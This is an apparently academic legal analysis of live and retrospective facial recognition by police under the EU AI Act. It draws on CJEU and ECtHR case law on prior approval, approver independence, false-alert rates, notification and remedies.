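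The exception also covers threats to life that have nothing to do with terrorism. For example, a man might tell a colleague that he will kill his former wife at the hospital where she works. This is a serious threat to public security, but public security ranks below national security, so the scan has to be targeted. Police can limit it to the hospital during her shift. But if officers at the entrance with his photograph would protect her just as well, the scan is not strictly necessary. They may do so at a small hospital, but may not at one with a dozen entrances and thousands of visitors.

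### Suspects and the Annex II offences

The offences in Annex II easily qualify as serious crime as the CJEU understands it. According to Recital 33, the EU's legislators based the list on the 32 offences for which the European arrest warrant lets states surrender suspects without checking that the conduct is a crime in both countries. They kept about half of these and required a maximum sentence of at least four years, compared with three for both the arrest warrant and the Italian phone records law that the CJEU accepted.

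The threshold can also exclude serious crimes. Giannini and Tas note that Italy has not written the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court into its own criminal law. In such a country, a war crime meets the threshold only if it also amounts to another offence on the list, such as murder.

Meeting the threshold is not enough to make a scan lawful. According to the recital, the threshold is meant to ensure that an offence is serious enough to "potentially justify" the use. As with phone records, the judge must still be able to refuse a scan where the particular case is clearly not serious.

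Searching for suspects is also the hardest aim to defend, because the crime has usually already happened. If the suspect is not about to hurt anyone, the police can generally wait for a bank payment or phone signal to reveal where he is. The search is easier to justify if he is likely to kill again or about to leave the country. Walde (2025), in *Surveilling the Surveillance*, a law thesis from Lund University, proposes that national laws expressly demand more proof of necessity for aims the CJEU ranks lower. This would be useful because Article 5 applies the same words, "strictly necessary", to a bomb threat and to a robbery committed last year.

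### Fifty thousand faces and one suspect

In this example, the police ask a judge to let them look for one murder suspect by scanning the 50,000 people who pass through a station each day. They estimate a one-in-ten chance that he will pass through on any given day. If he does, the software recognises him nine times out of ten.

The expected number of correct alerts per day is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The expected number of false alerts is 50,000 times the false alert rate, which is the share of innocent passers-by the software wrongly flags. The table shows the result for four rates, the last two of which come from tests and police reports discussed below.

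| False alert rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct | False alerts for each time the police find him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.2% | 556 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.8 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.2 | 35% | 2 |

A system that is right about 99.9% of innocent people can therefore be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert, because almost everybody it scans is innocent. This explains some of the confusion over accuracy. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) states that the London pilots were accurate only about 19% of the time. The figure matches a 2019 study by researchers at the University of Essex, who could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Because 19% is the share of alerts that were right, it is compatible with a police claim that the software almost never flags an innocent passer-by.

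Better software improves every figure in the table but only slightly reduces the number of people scanned. On these assumptions, the police must scan an average of 556,000 faces over about 11 days to find the suspect once. With software that never missed him, they would still need to scan 500,000 faces over ten days. A tip that raises the chance that he will pass to one in two makes a much larger difference, reducing the average to about 111,000 faces. A judge should therefore ask why the police expect the suspect to be at the station before asking how accurate the cameras are.

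### What tests and police figures show

The 2023 tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, are the best independent evidence on the London police's software. The 90% detection rate in the example is close to the 89% that the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.6. The false alert rate of 1 in 60,000 is the laboratory's result for a watchlist of 1,000 people. A scan for one person should produce far fewer false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with only one face. The AI Act's condition that the police target a specific individual therefore also protects passers-by from mistakes.

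Police have reported still lower rates. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000. The scans led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A later test of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, produced one false alert among 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all correct.

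These figures come from the forces themselves and leave out people the cameras missed, because officers do not know who they were. Only a test with volunteers, like the laboratory's, can measure how often the cameras miss someone.

Eight of the London force's ten false alerts concerned Black people. The force answered that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful. If three in ten of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would concern Black people by chance only about once in 600 times. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if roughly half of the people scanned were Black. The make-up of the watchlists may explain part of the imbalance, because software is more likely to confuse people who resemble those on the list, but that would not make the stops any fairer to the people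 concerned.

The London arrest figures are also a poor guide to what a scan under the AI Act would achieve. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about one arrest for every 3,500 people scanned. The police were using watchlists of many thousands of people, including some wanted for theft. In the example above, they scan about 160 times as many people for each success because they are looking for one man.

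A trial at London railway stations shows how a scan can fail even when the software works. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September the total had passed 500,000, at a cost of £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, still reports only one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. The false alert rate was very low, but a court applying strict necessity would ask what scanning half a million people had contributed, and these figures show no measurable contribution. The force could reply that the cameras deterred wanted people from using the stations, but it would need evidence.

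### Should the EU have banned it completely?

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's features in public places. They objected that such systems process the data of a disproportionate number of people to identify only a few, and that people would lose their anonymity in public. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live scanning in June 2023, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports, but gave it up in the negotiations that December.

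EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still holds that scanning the public can never be strictly necessary and proportionate, because it treats everyone as guilty until proven innocent. It also warns that the exceptions may do harm that the ban does not undo. It writes that no EU country had explicitly legalised live public facial recognition before the AI Act, which now describes how a country can do so.

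Asress Gikay, a lecturer in law at Brunel University in London, took the opposite view while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He concedes in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use* that the technology has led to wrongful arrests, misidentifies some ethnic groups more often and could normalise surveillance. He considers the exceptions a reasonable answer to these risks because they allow only a few aims, require the police to justify its use and require approval in advance. He thinks a complete ban would give up real benefits in exceptional cases without reducing surveillance much, since companies already collect vast amounts of personal data and police already use ordinary camera footage.

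His point about exceptional cases is the stronger one. A parent whose child has been abducted would not accept that scanning a station for an afternoon is always disproportionate, and the CJEU's ruling on places where people disappear suggests the judges would not either. The comparison with existing surveillance is weaker because an advertising company cannot arrest anyone and an ordinary street camera does not check passers-by against a police list.

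Police leaders defend live facial recognition by pointing to its results. After the High Court upheld the London policy, the Commissioner, Mark Rowley, described the technology as one of policing's biggest breakthroughs. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, he cited more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. The force has also credited facial recognition with helping to bring London's murder rate to a record low. The arrests are real, but testing the claim about murders would require a comparison with similar places that did not use the cameras. Strict necessity also depends on how many of the people arrested the police would have found by other means, which neither the arrest total nor the murder rate shows.

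EDRi is probably wrong that a scan can never be strictly necessary, but its case for a ban does not depend on that. A legislature that doubts the police will keep to the exceptions may ban scanning even if it would occasionally be justified. To scan one station on one afternoon, the police must already have cameras, software, watchlists and trained officers, and once they have paid for these there will be pressure to use them for other crimes. Gikay relies on prior approval to resist that pressure. The AI Act lets each member state choose between these positions.

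## Who must approve each use, and when?

Prior approval restrains the police only if the person who gives it is independent of them, decides before the cameras start, and knows enough to refuse. Article 5 of the AI Act sets out a procedure for approving live biometric identification. In cases about phone records and a seized phone, the CJEU has worked out what independence, timing and the power to refuse mean.

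### The steps before a live scan

The police must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of how the system could affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, it should describe the purpose and legal basis, where the watchlist images come from, how accurate the system is and whether less intrusive means exist. It should also explain how officers will check matches and how people the system wrongly identifies can complain. It has to consider the target, the other people on the watchlist and anyone nearby. The Guidelines tell the police to follow the requirements of Article 27 even before it applies.

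The police must also register the system in an EU database. The entry goes into a secure section that the public cannot see.

Both steps concern the system in general. For each use, the police must then send a reasoned request to a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. The authority may approve the scan only if "objective evidence or clear indications" satisfy it that the scan is necessary and proportionate for one of the three permitted aims. The scan's duration, area and targets must also be limited to what is strictly necessary. The Commission calls this a double assessment, because the police assess necessity in general and an outside authority then checks the particular case.

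In the Commission's example of a city festival, the police may not scan everyone at the entrances in the hope of catching people wanted for drug trafficking. But if they have a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking under a European arrest warrant, and reason to believe he will attend, Article 5 may allow the scan.

The police can install cameras capable of facial recognition at a station without this approval, but they need it each time they use the cameras for live identification. The Act does not define how long one "use" may last, so a government could try to treat a whole summer of scanning as a single use. The Guidelines rule out an indefinite or vague period and tie the length of the scan to the facts that justify it.

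### When the police cannot wait

In an urgent case, the police may start scanning before they request approval, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. *Recital 35*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, limits urgency to situations where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". The police must keep the scan to the absolute minimum and explain why they did not ask earlier. A football match scheduled months in advance would be unlikely to count as urgent.

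The European Commission's example of an attack on a Christmas market that kills 12 people is a much clearer case. The police look for the fleeing attacker at the nearest station and at the stations where trains from there will arrive. The Commission counts the 24 hours from the first comparison of faces and expects the police to provide the system's logs as proof.

If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the images, templates and matches. In the Commission's view, they must also delete any watchlist they built specifically for that search. They may keep data they obtained lawfully in another way, such as an existing custody photograph. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee may hold the data until the final decision.

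The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision. The CJEU is stricter and requires the review itself to take place within a short time in urgent cases. National law should therefore set a deadline for the authority's decision too. Italy already does this for phone records, under a provision that Gialuz quotes. A prosecutor who obtains records urgently must inform a judge within 48 hours, and the judge has another 48 hours to decide. For live scanning, the second period should be much shorter, since the police can finish a search in an afternoon.

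### Who counts as independent?

An Estonian court sentenced a woman, H.K., to two years in prison for several thefts, for using someone else's bank card, and for violence against people involved in court proceedings. The evidence included phone records that investigators had obtained with the approval of the public prosecutor's office. Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to look for evidence both for and against a suspect.

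In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the CJEU held that whoever approves access to traffic and location data must be a third party who is not involved in the investigation and is neutral between the parties to the criminal case. A prosecutor's office that directs the investigation and later argues the case in court cannot meet that condition, even if its staff are conscientious. The suspect usually does not know about the request, so her side is considered only if the person deciding is willing to consider it.

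In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the murder case about stored phone records, Irish law let a police chief superintendent decide on investigators' requests, with help from a police unit that had some autonomy. The CJEU held that he was not a third party either. Irish law also provided a complaints procedure and later supervision by a judge, but the court held that later review cannot replace prior review because it comes too late to prevent excessive access.

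The European Commission applies the same test to Article 5(3), including to investigating judges who supervise police work on the case. In France and Belgium, investigating judges lead some criminal investigations, so being a judge does not guarantee independence.

The CJEU derived the need for neutrality from the Charter's proportionality requirement, so a government could not avoid it by arguing that Article 5(3) accepts any "judicial authority" and that some prosecutors count as judicial authorities under the rules on the European arrest warrant. Gialuz makes a better argument about scans that aim to prevent a crime. He thinks EU law does not strictly require a judge for them, because the prosecutor is not yet leading an investigation at that stage and *Prokuratuur* therefore does not directly apply. In Italy, a draft decree gave prosecutors the role of approving such scans, and live scanning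 has since begun, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

Gialuz still recommends a judge, partly because prosecutors would be deciding requests from the same police chiefs they ask for officers to staff investigations. That is a good reason to choose a judge even if a court would accept a prosecutor. If the scan is meant to find a suspect in an investigation that the prosecutor is leading, *Prokuratuur* almost certainly rules out approval by that prosecutor.

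### The power to refuse

An independent judge offers little protection if the law dictates the decision. The Italian law in the stolen-phones case carried this risk, so the CJEU insisted that the judge be able to refuse. eucrim's *ECJ requirements for access to telephone connection data* explains that a judge who cannot refuse cannot balance the investigation against the rights of the people affected. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU C-178/22 / Judgment* (2024) shows that the judge decides whether an offence is manifestly not serious in light of conditions in the country concerned.

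The case most directly relevant to facial recognition began in February 2021, when Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man, CG. Police searched his home and seized his phone when he refused to give them access. They tried to unlock it, first locally and then in Vienna, without approval from a prosecutor or a court. The offence carried at most one year in prison.

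In *Landeck* (2024), the CJEU held that the Law Enforcement Directive applies even when police try and fail to open a phone. Because access could reveal almost every part of the owner's life, police need prior approval from a court or independent body except in urgent cases. Where the owner is under investigation, the suspicion must rest on "objective and sufficient evidence". That court or body must be able to restrict access as well as refuse it.

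The earlier rulings on approval concerned data held by telephone and internet companies. *Landeck* applied the Directive, which also governs police use of facial recognition, and this makes it hard for a government to argue that only telecommunications law requires prior approval. The power to restrict a request would matter for live scans too. If the police asked to scan a whole station for a week, a judge could approve one entrance for one afternoon.

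### When may the police act without prior approval?

The CJEU made an exception in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). Rightholders' organisations collected the IP addresses of people who appeared to be sharing copyrighted works, and a French authority obtained their names to send them warnings. According to eucrim, the French court that referred the case considered prior review nearly impracticable because the authority handled so many names.

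The CJEU did not require a court to approve each request for the name behind an IP address, as long as companies stored the addresses separately from other data, because a name alone reveals little. But if the same person is caught repeatedly, linking the name to the works they shared could reveal more. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment*, a court or an independent body must approve that link beforehand, and the review cannot be entirely automated.

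La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group that brought the case, called the ruling a major U-turn. It objected in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that authorities could now get mass, automated access for petty purposes. The ruling relaxed the earlier case law, but the exception depends on how little each request reveals. A police force could not use it to avoid judges merely because it scans too often for them to keep up.

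### What the ECtHR accepts

The ECtHR asks similar questions about the approver but is more flexible about timing. In *Zakharov*, Russian judges could not properly verify the suspicion against a person, partly because the police did not have to show them information from informers.

For live biometric identification, the reasonable suspicion test works for suspects but needs adapting for victims and missing people, who are not suspected of anything. For them, the judge can ask what facts show that the person is in danger and likely to pass the cameras. No version of the test gives grounds to suspect the other passers-by, so the approver has to consider them when weighing necessity.

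The ECtHR sometimes accepts later review by a court in place of prior court approval. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police investigating bomb attacks had put a satellite tracker in the car of a suspect's accomplice without a court order. The ECtHR accepted this because the trial court could review the tracking and exclude the evidence, and because tracking a car reveals less than tapping a phone. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted phone taps approved by a minister. An important reason was that anyone who suspected a tap could complain to a special tribunal, which could cancel the warrant and order the recordings destroyed.

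In *Szabó and Vissy*, the court was stricter and treated control by an independent body, normally a judge, as the rule. After *Glukhin*, a government would also struggle to defend live face scanning by relying on *Uzun*.

### Searching recorded footage

The AI Act is more lenient when the police search recorded images than when they scan live. The table compares its rules on live scanning with Article 26(10), which covers recorded images (European Commission, *Article 26*).

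| | Live scan | Search of recorded images |
|---|---|---|
| Offences, when looking for a suspect | The 16 in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| When the police must apply | Before the scan, or within 24 hours of starting if it is urgent | Before the search or within 48 hours, whether or not it is urgent |
| Who decides | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | A judicial authority, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
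| Exemption from approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect |
| After a refusal | Stop and delete all data and results | Stop and delete the personal data linked to the search |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 26(10) requires approval for targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of an offence. It does not require approval to search for a witness or a missing person, but it bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a specific missing person. It also omits the word "independent" when it describes the administrative authority.

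The exemption covers the first identification of a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". In the typical case Gialuz describes, a camera records a crime in a public place, and the police have a face but no name. On his reading, the exemption ends once they have a name, so they need approval to check whether a robber whom witnesses have already identified appears in footage from other places.

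### Is the lighter treatment justified?

There is a good argument for the exemption. An officer who compares one robber's face with police records does not scan a crowd, and the result may be only a name. Police have long compared fingerprints from crime scenes with their records without asking a judge each time. If every such search needed approval, investigations of burglaries and assaults could slow considerably.

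The 48-hour rule for recorded footage is much harder to defend. A suspect at a station may be gone in five minutes, but police can preserve footage and search it the next day. They therefore have less reason than in a live scan to search before seeking approval, yet the Act lets them do so even when nothing is urgent.

The rule may also give the police less freedom than it appears to. If access to data risks a serious interference with fundamental rights, the CJEU accepts later approval only in urgent cases. Article 26(10) leaves the Law Enforcement Directive intact, so *Landeck* still requires an independent body to approve a search of recorded images in advance if the interference is serious enough.

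The CJEU has not decided which face searches are that serious. Searching months of station footage for one man can show where he travels and whom he meets, much like the location data in *Prokuratuur*. A single comparison to find a name reveals less. A government could liken it to finding the name behind an IP address, although a face template, unlike an IP address, is sensitive data under Article 10 of the Directive.

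Identifying someone from a single photograph can also reveal their political activity. The police who searched for the Austrian climate protester already had a picture of him at a demonstration, so the match linked his name to a political act. Police could invoke the exemption in such a case if they believed the picture showed an offence, and nobody outside the force would check that belief first. Before the search, a judge could have asked what offence the picture showed. Member states may pass stricter laws, and they should at least require approval before police identify people from pictures of demonstrations.

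### Can a judge decide without error rates and watchlist details?

Article 5 leaves the exact contents of the request to national law. The impact assessment describes the system's accuracy and the sources of the watchlist, and the European Commission expects the approving authority to build on it. But Article 5 does not expressly require the police to attach the assessment to the request. The police write the assessment before they first use the system, so it cannot contain the details of each later scan.

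Those details can change the number of false alerts. At the false alert rates the National Physical Laboratory measured, the station with 50,000 passengers a day would have about one false alert a day with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about eight with 10,000. A judge who knew only the suspect's name and the station could not tell which of these scans the police were proposing.

Judges can approve phone taps without studying how they work because a tap on the right number reliably records that phone. With a face scan, the settings that the police choose partly determine whether it finds the suspect and how many innocent people officers stop. In *Prokuratuur*, the CJEU noted that a judge has to assess an interference before anyone has seen the data, and so must rely on the risks that this type of data generally carries. For a face scan, those risks include false alerts.

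Judges do not need to test the software themselves. In the French copyright case, the CJEU required an independent body to review the authority's system regularly, including its "effectiveness and reliability" (*Case C-470/21, La Quadrature du Net and Others*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A national law could require such tests for facial recognition and require the police to include the latest results in each request. The request should also state the match threshold, the size and source of the watchlist, the expected number of passers-by, and why the police expect the target to be there.

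The size of the watchlist also determines whether individual approval is practical. At the rate London's police scanned in 2024 and 2025, a court would receive about 14 requests a month, which it could manage. But it could not examine the case for including each of the thousands of people on a typical London watchlist. Under the AI Act it should not have to, because the police may look only for specifically targeted individuals. The Commission does accept a watchlist of known members of a terrorist group when the police expect an attack and do not know who will carry it out. A judge could reasonably ask for the evidence linking each person on that list to the group.

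Missing error rates can cause problems again at trial. *Prokuratuur* leaves the use of unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to national law, but it requires criminal courts to disregard phone data obtained in breach of EU law when the defendant cannot comment effectively on the data, the judges have no knowledge of the field, and the data are likely to have a decisive influence on the findings. If the police scanned without valid approval, a defendant could argue that the same rule should apply to a face match with an unknown error rate.

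## What oversight must follow the use?

A judge who approves a face scan knows only what the police intend to do. Whether officers kept to the approved hours, put extra names on the watchlist or stopped the wrong people becomes clear later, and often only to the police. Unlike someone whose home the police search, a person whose face a camera compares with a watchlist usually does not know that there is anything to complain about. Checks after the use have to make up for this, and the ECtHR has been working out how since 1978.

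### Klass and the person who does not know

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open letters and tap phones to protect the state. None of them could show that anyone had listened to him. The ECtHR heard the case anyway, because otherwise no one could challenge a measure that was kept secret.

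The court examined how surveillance is overseen when the authorities order it, while they carry it out and after it ends. Until it ends, the target cannot take part in the oversight without learning of the surveillance, so someone independent has to protect their interests. The court thought a judge was the best choice but accepted the German arrangement, in which a three-member commission could stop a minister's surveillance orders and a parliamentary board with opposition members monitored how the law worked.

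After surveillance ends, people have little chance of going to court unless someone tells them about it. The court did not require notice in every case, because telling a target can reveal how a service works and whom it watches. It upheld the German law because the authorities had to inform people as soon as they could without endangering the purpose of the surveillance.

### Why the British and Swedish systems failed

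In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, disclosed that the British agency GCHQ was intercepting internet traffic in bulk. Campaign groups and journalists complained to the ECtHR. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber set out eight things that a law on bulk interception must define:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may intercept in bulk
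2. the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications
3. the procedure for approval
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on interception and storage, and when the authorities must delete the material
7. how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about breaches
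8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can do about breaches.

In *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally*, the lawyers Neerhut and Hutson treat supervision and remedies as the main addition to the older *Weber* list. The court had already considered both in earlier cases, including *Zakharov*, but it now expected the law itself to define them. It judges the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard at one stage can partly compensate for a weaker one elsewhere.

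The British system failed mainly at the authorisation stage, because a minister approved the warrants and requests did not have to state which categories of search terms analysts would use. But the court was satisfied with the later checks by the commissioner who inspected the agencies and by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which heard complaints. It had already accepted the tribunal in *Kennedy*.

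In Sweden, a special court approved interception in advance, and in 2018 a smaller panel of the ECtHR unanimously found no violation, as Verfassungsblog (2021) recounts. The Grand Chamber disagreed in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and no duty to consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. Its handling of complaints was also flawed. The inspectorate that answered individuals who asked whether the signals agency had treated them lawfully also made operational decisions, such as giving the agency access to cables. It might therefore have to assess its own activities, and it did not have to give reasons.

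Article 5(3) of the AI Act lets an independent administrative authority approve live biometric identification, and a government might give that role to its data protection authority. If the same authority then handled complaints about the scans, it would be reviewing its own decisions.

The eight criteria concern bulk interception, but the ECtHR also applies this kind of scrutiny beyond communications. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), it applied safeguards like those for phone taps to a Hungarian power that included secretly filming people in public places. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), it applied its surveillance principles to intelligence officers placed inside private organisations, and according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026) it found neither effective oversight nor a remedy. A government would therefore struggle to argue that these rules apply only to communications.

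### Supervision that exists on paper

Bulgaria's National Bureau supervised covert surveillance, but in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the ECtHR found that the law did not guarantee that all the Bureau's members were independent of the services they supervised. The Bureau could not see everything it needed or order the destruction of recordings. ROL Platform's *Legal flaws in the legal protections of secret surveillance* adds that authorities could obtain communications data without submitting supporting material, and that decisions granting access did not have to include reasons.

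The Bureau had apparently not improved by the time of *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). In 2021 Bulgaria's interior minister said several authorities had been intercepting the communications of politicians and activists almost "round the clock". Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights association, asked the Bureau whether anyone had spied on him. It wrote to the five authorities that could have done so. Three answered no, and the other two sent classified replies. The Bureau then told Kanev it had found no sign of unlawful surveillance. Since it informs people only about unlawful surveillance, its answer would have been the same if a service had lawfully tapped his phone for months.

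In Poland, courts rather than a bureau had to approve covert surveillance, but according to Notes from Poland's *Polish surveillance law violates human rights, rules European court* (2024), the law did not require them to confirm a reasonable suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights' press release on *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024), reports three violations in the case, which five Polish nationals brought. The violations concerned covert surveillance by the police and other services, the storage of everyone's communications data, and surveillance under an anti-terrorism law. EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights* recounts that the applicants had called the oversight illusory.

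These cases are directly relevant to the data protection authorities that are to supervise face scans. In *Kanev*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such an authority can be an effective safeguard, but only if it has direct access to the data. An authority that only sends the police a questionnaire and files the answer does not meet that standard. Article 47 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires states to give the authority access to all the personal data the police process and to all the information it needs, but the Directive does not cover national security. In Bulgaria it was unclear whether the data protection authority could examine the security agency's operational files, and in the only known case it had decided that this was not its job.

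### Telling people once it is safe

In *Szelényi*, a police watchdog could secretly test the honesty of Hungarian doctors and civil servants by staging situations such as the offer of a bribe. It ran 8,830 tests in ten years, 137 of which led to criminal or administrative proceedings. Afterwards each person learned that a test had taken place and had ended, but not whether they had been filmed. The European Court of Human Rights held that such a bare notice made it inherently difficult to seek a remedy. A letter telling someone only that "the police have used facial recognition" on them would have the same defect. It would need to give at least the date, place, reason and legal basis.

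The CJEU is stricter than *Klass* about when to notify. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, it required authorities that obtain someone's phone records to tell that person as soon as doing so can no longer harm the investigation. Under its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling on automated screening, authorities only have to publish general information about the screening for the population as a whole. If the software picks someone out and the authorities then identify them, they must notify that person individually once it is safe to do so.

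That rule suits live face scanning well. The police cannot notify a commuter who produced no match without first identifying her, which would intrude on her more than the scan did. Signs at the station and a public record of where and when the police scanned are the most she can reasonably expect. Anyone officers identified through a match should get an individual notice, including people the software mistook for someone else.

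The AI Act itself does not require the police to inform the people affected by their use of a system. Article 5 contains no such duty. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to inform the people affected, but for law enforcement it refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Under Article 13, the police must publish general information, such as the purposes for which they use data. They must also give people further details "in specific cases", which the Directive does not define, particularly if they collected the data without the person's knowledge. National law may let them delay, restrict or omit those details to protect an investigation.

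*Landeck*, the seized-phone case, makes Article 13 more demanding. The owner did not learn that police had tried to unlock his phone until an officer testified in court. The CJEU held that, as soon as it would no longer endanger their work, the police must tell the owner why a court or independent body approved access. The same reasoning should apply to face scans that need approval, at least for people on the watchlist and people the police identified.

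The Austrian climate protester's case shows how little the Directive achieves when police say nothing. According to the decision by the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2026), officers made the comparison on 5 April 2023 and questioned him that June, but he learned of it only on 19 April 2024, through his own request. Austrian law lets people complain within a year of learning about an incident, and no more than three years after it happened. He filed his complaint one day before the deadline. If he had not made the request, his right to complain would have expired in April 2026 without his knowing he had it.

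National law can do much better. For many kinds of covert measure, Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires the authorities to notify the people affected, and a court must approve any delay beyond 12 months. The police have to trace unidentified bystanders to notify them only if the intrusion is serious enough to justify it. A law on live biometric identification could copy these rules.

### A remedy that does not wait for notice

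Notice of surveillance may come late or never, so the ECtHR looks for a remedy that people can use when they only suspect it. Polish law offered almost none. According to an account from the applicants' side in about:intel, people could hardly prove surveillance unless evidence of it turned up at their own criminal trial. The applicants had to send their complaints to the heads of the services they suspected.

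Kanev was at least able to go to court when the security agency refused to tell him whether it had collected information on him or his association. The judges never asked to see the agency's files, even privately, and accepted that disclosure would be harmful without knowing why the agency thought so. The European Court of Human Rights held that an agency may refuse to confirm or deny surveillance, but that an independent body must then be able to act for the person. That body must offer fair proceedings, obtain all the relevant material, check whether the data processing complies with the Convention, and give binding, reasoned decisions. Bulgaria had no such body, so the refusal was not "in accordance with the law". The judgment came from a chamber, and either side had three months to ask the Grand Chamber to rehear the case.

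EU law has a similar mechanism for police data. If the police refuse someone access to their data, Article 17 of the Directive lets that person ask the supervisory authority to check the data for them. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), a Belgian man had been refused a security clearance because of records that he had attended ten demonstrations. The supervisory body told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The CJEU held that this reply was a binding decision that he must be able to challenge in court, and that the court must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it even if he could not see them.

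Someone who merely suspects that a station camera matched their face can therefore ask the police, then the data protection authority, and then a court. This fills much of the gap in the AI Act, but only for people who already suspect something and are patient enough to go through several rounds of letters. The volunteer whom officers stopped near London Bridge knew that something had gone wrong, but a person whom officers quietly followed home after a camera match would not.

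### Deleting the data but keeping a record

Both courts treat deletion as a basic safeguard, and the ECtHR expects the reviewing body to be able to order it. But deletion can also destroy evidence a complainant needs. In Hungary, if an honesty test found no crime, the watchdog had 30 days from the end of the test to destroy nearly everything it had collected. That protected the doctor's privacy but made it hard to establish later what the officers had recorded.

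When police scan faces live, they can keep a record of the operation without keeping the faces. The record could contain the place and hours of the scan, the match threshold, the size of the watchlist, the number of faces scanned, each alert and what officers did about it. The Directive already requires automated police systems to log when someone consults or discloses data and, as far as possible, who did so. The police need to keep records of matches longer, ideally until the deadline for complaints has passed, with access restricted to the supervisor and the person concerned. The Austrian protester could show what had happened because the police still had the report of his match.

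### Can a court convict on an unlawful match?

The Convention does not automatically require courts to exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating someone's privacy. In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), police hid a microphone at a house in Sheffield, with no statute allowing it, and recorded a man admitting his part in importing heroin. The recording was practically the only evidence against him. The ECtHR found a violation of Article 8 but considered the trial fair, because he had been able to contest the recording's authenticity and use.

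The defendant must have a real chance to test the evidence. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the ECtHR found a teacher's trial unfair because he had no proper opportunity to test the data behind the main evidence against him, his alleged use of an encrypted messaging app. A defendant identified by a face match would likewise need the image, the threshold, the similarity score and the other candidates. The Austrian software ranked a photograph of the protester first, with a score of 91.15%. That score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person, and it doesn't show how close the second candidate came.

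The CJEU also leaves admissibility mainly to national law, apart from the rule in *Prokuratuur* on evidence that a defendant cannot effectively challenge. Its 2024 judgment on messages from the encrypted phone service EncroChat repeated the rule without the condition that the evidence come from a field the judges know nothing about. This may make the rule easier to use against face matches, but the rule still does not help defendants who can challenge the evidence. The murderer in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* won his argument about phone records at the CJEU, but Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024.

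Excluding evidence would also do little to discourage unlawful live scans. When the police scan a station for a murder suspect, they already have the evidence that made him a suspect, and the match only tells them where he is. A court could disregard the match and still convict him. The innocent people whom the cameras scanned will have no trial at which to challenge the scan.

### What the AI Act adds

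The Act's own checks after a live scan mostly inform authorities and not the people scanned.

| Check | What the Act requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of each use | Police inform the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority | No sensitive operational data |
| National annual reports | Both authorities report to the Commission, including how many requests for approval were made and their results | The reports go to the Commission |
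| EU annual report | The Commission publishes combined figures | No sensitive operational data |
| Register | Police enter the system in an EU database | The public cannot see police entries |
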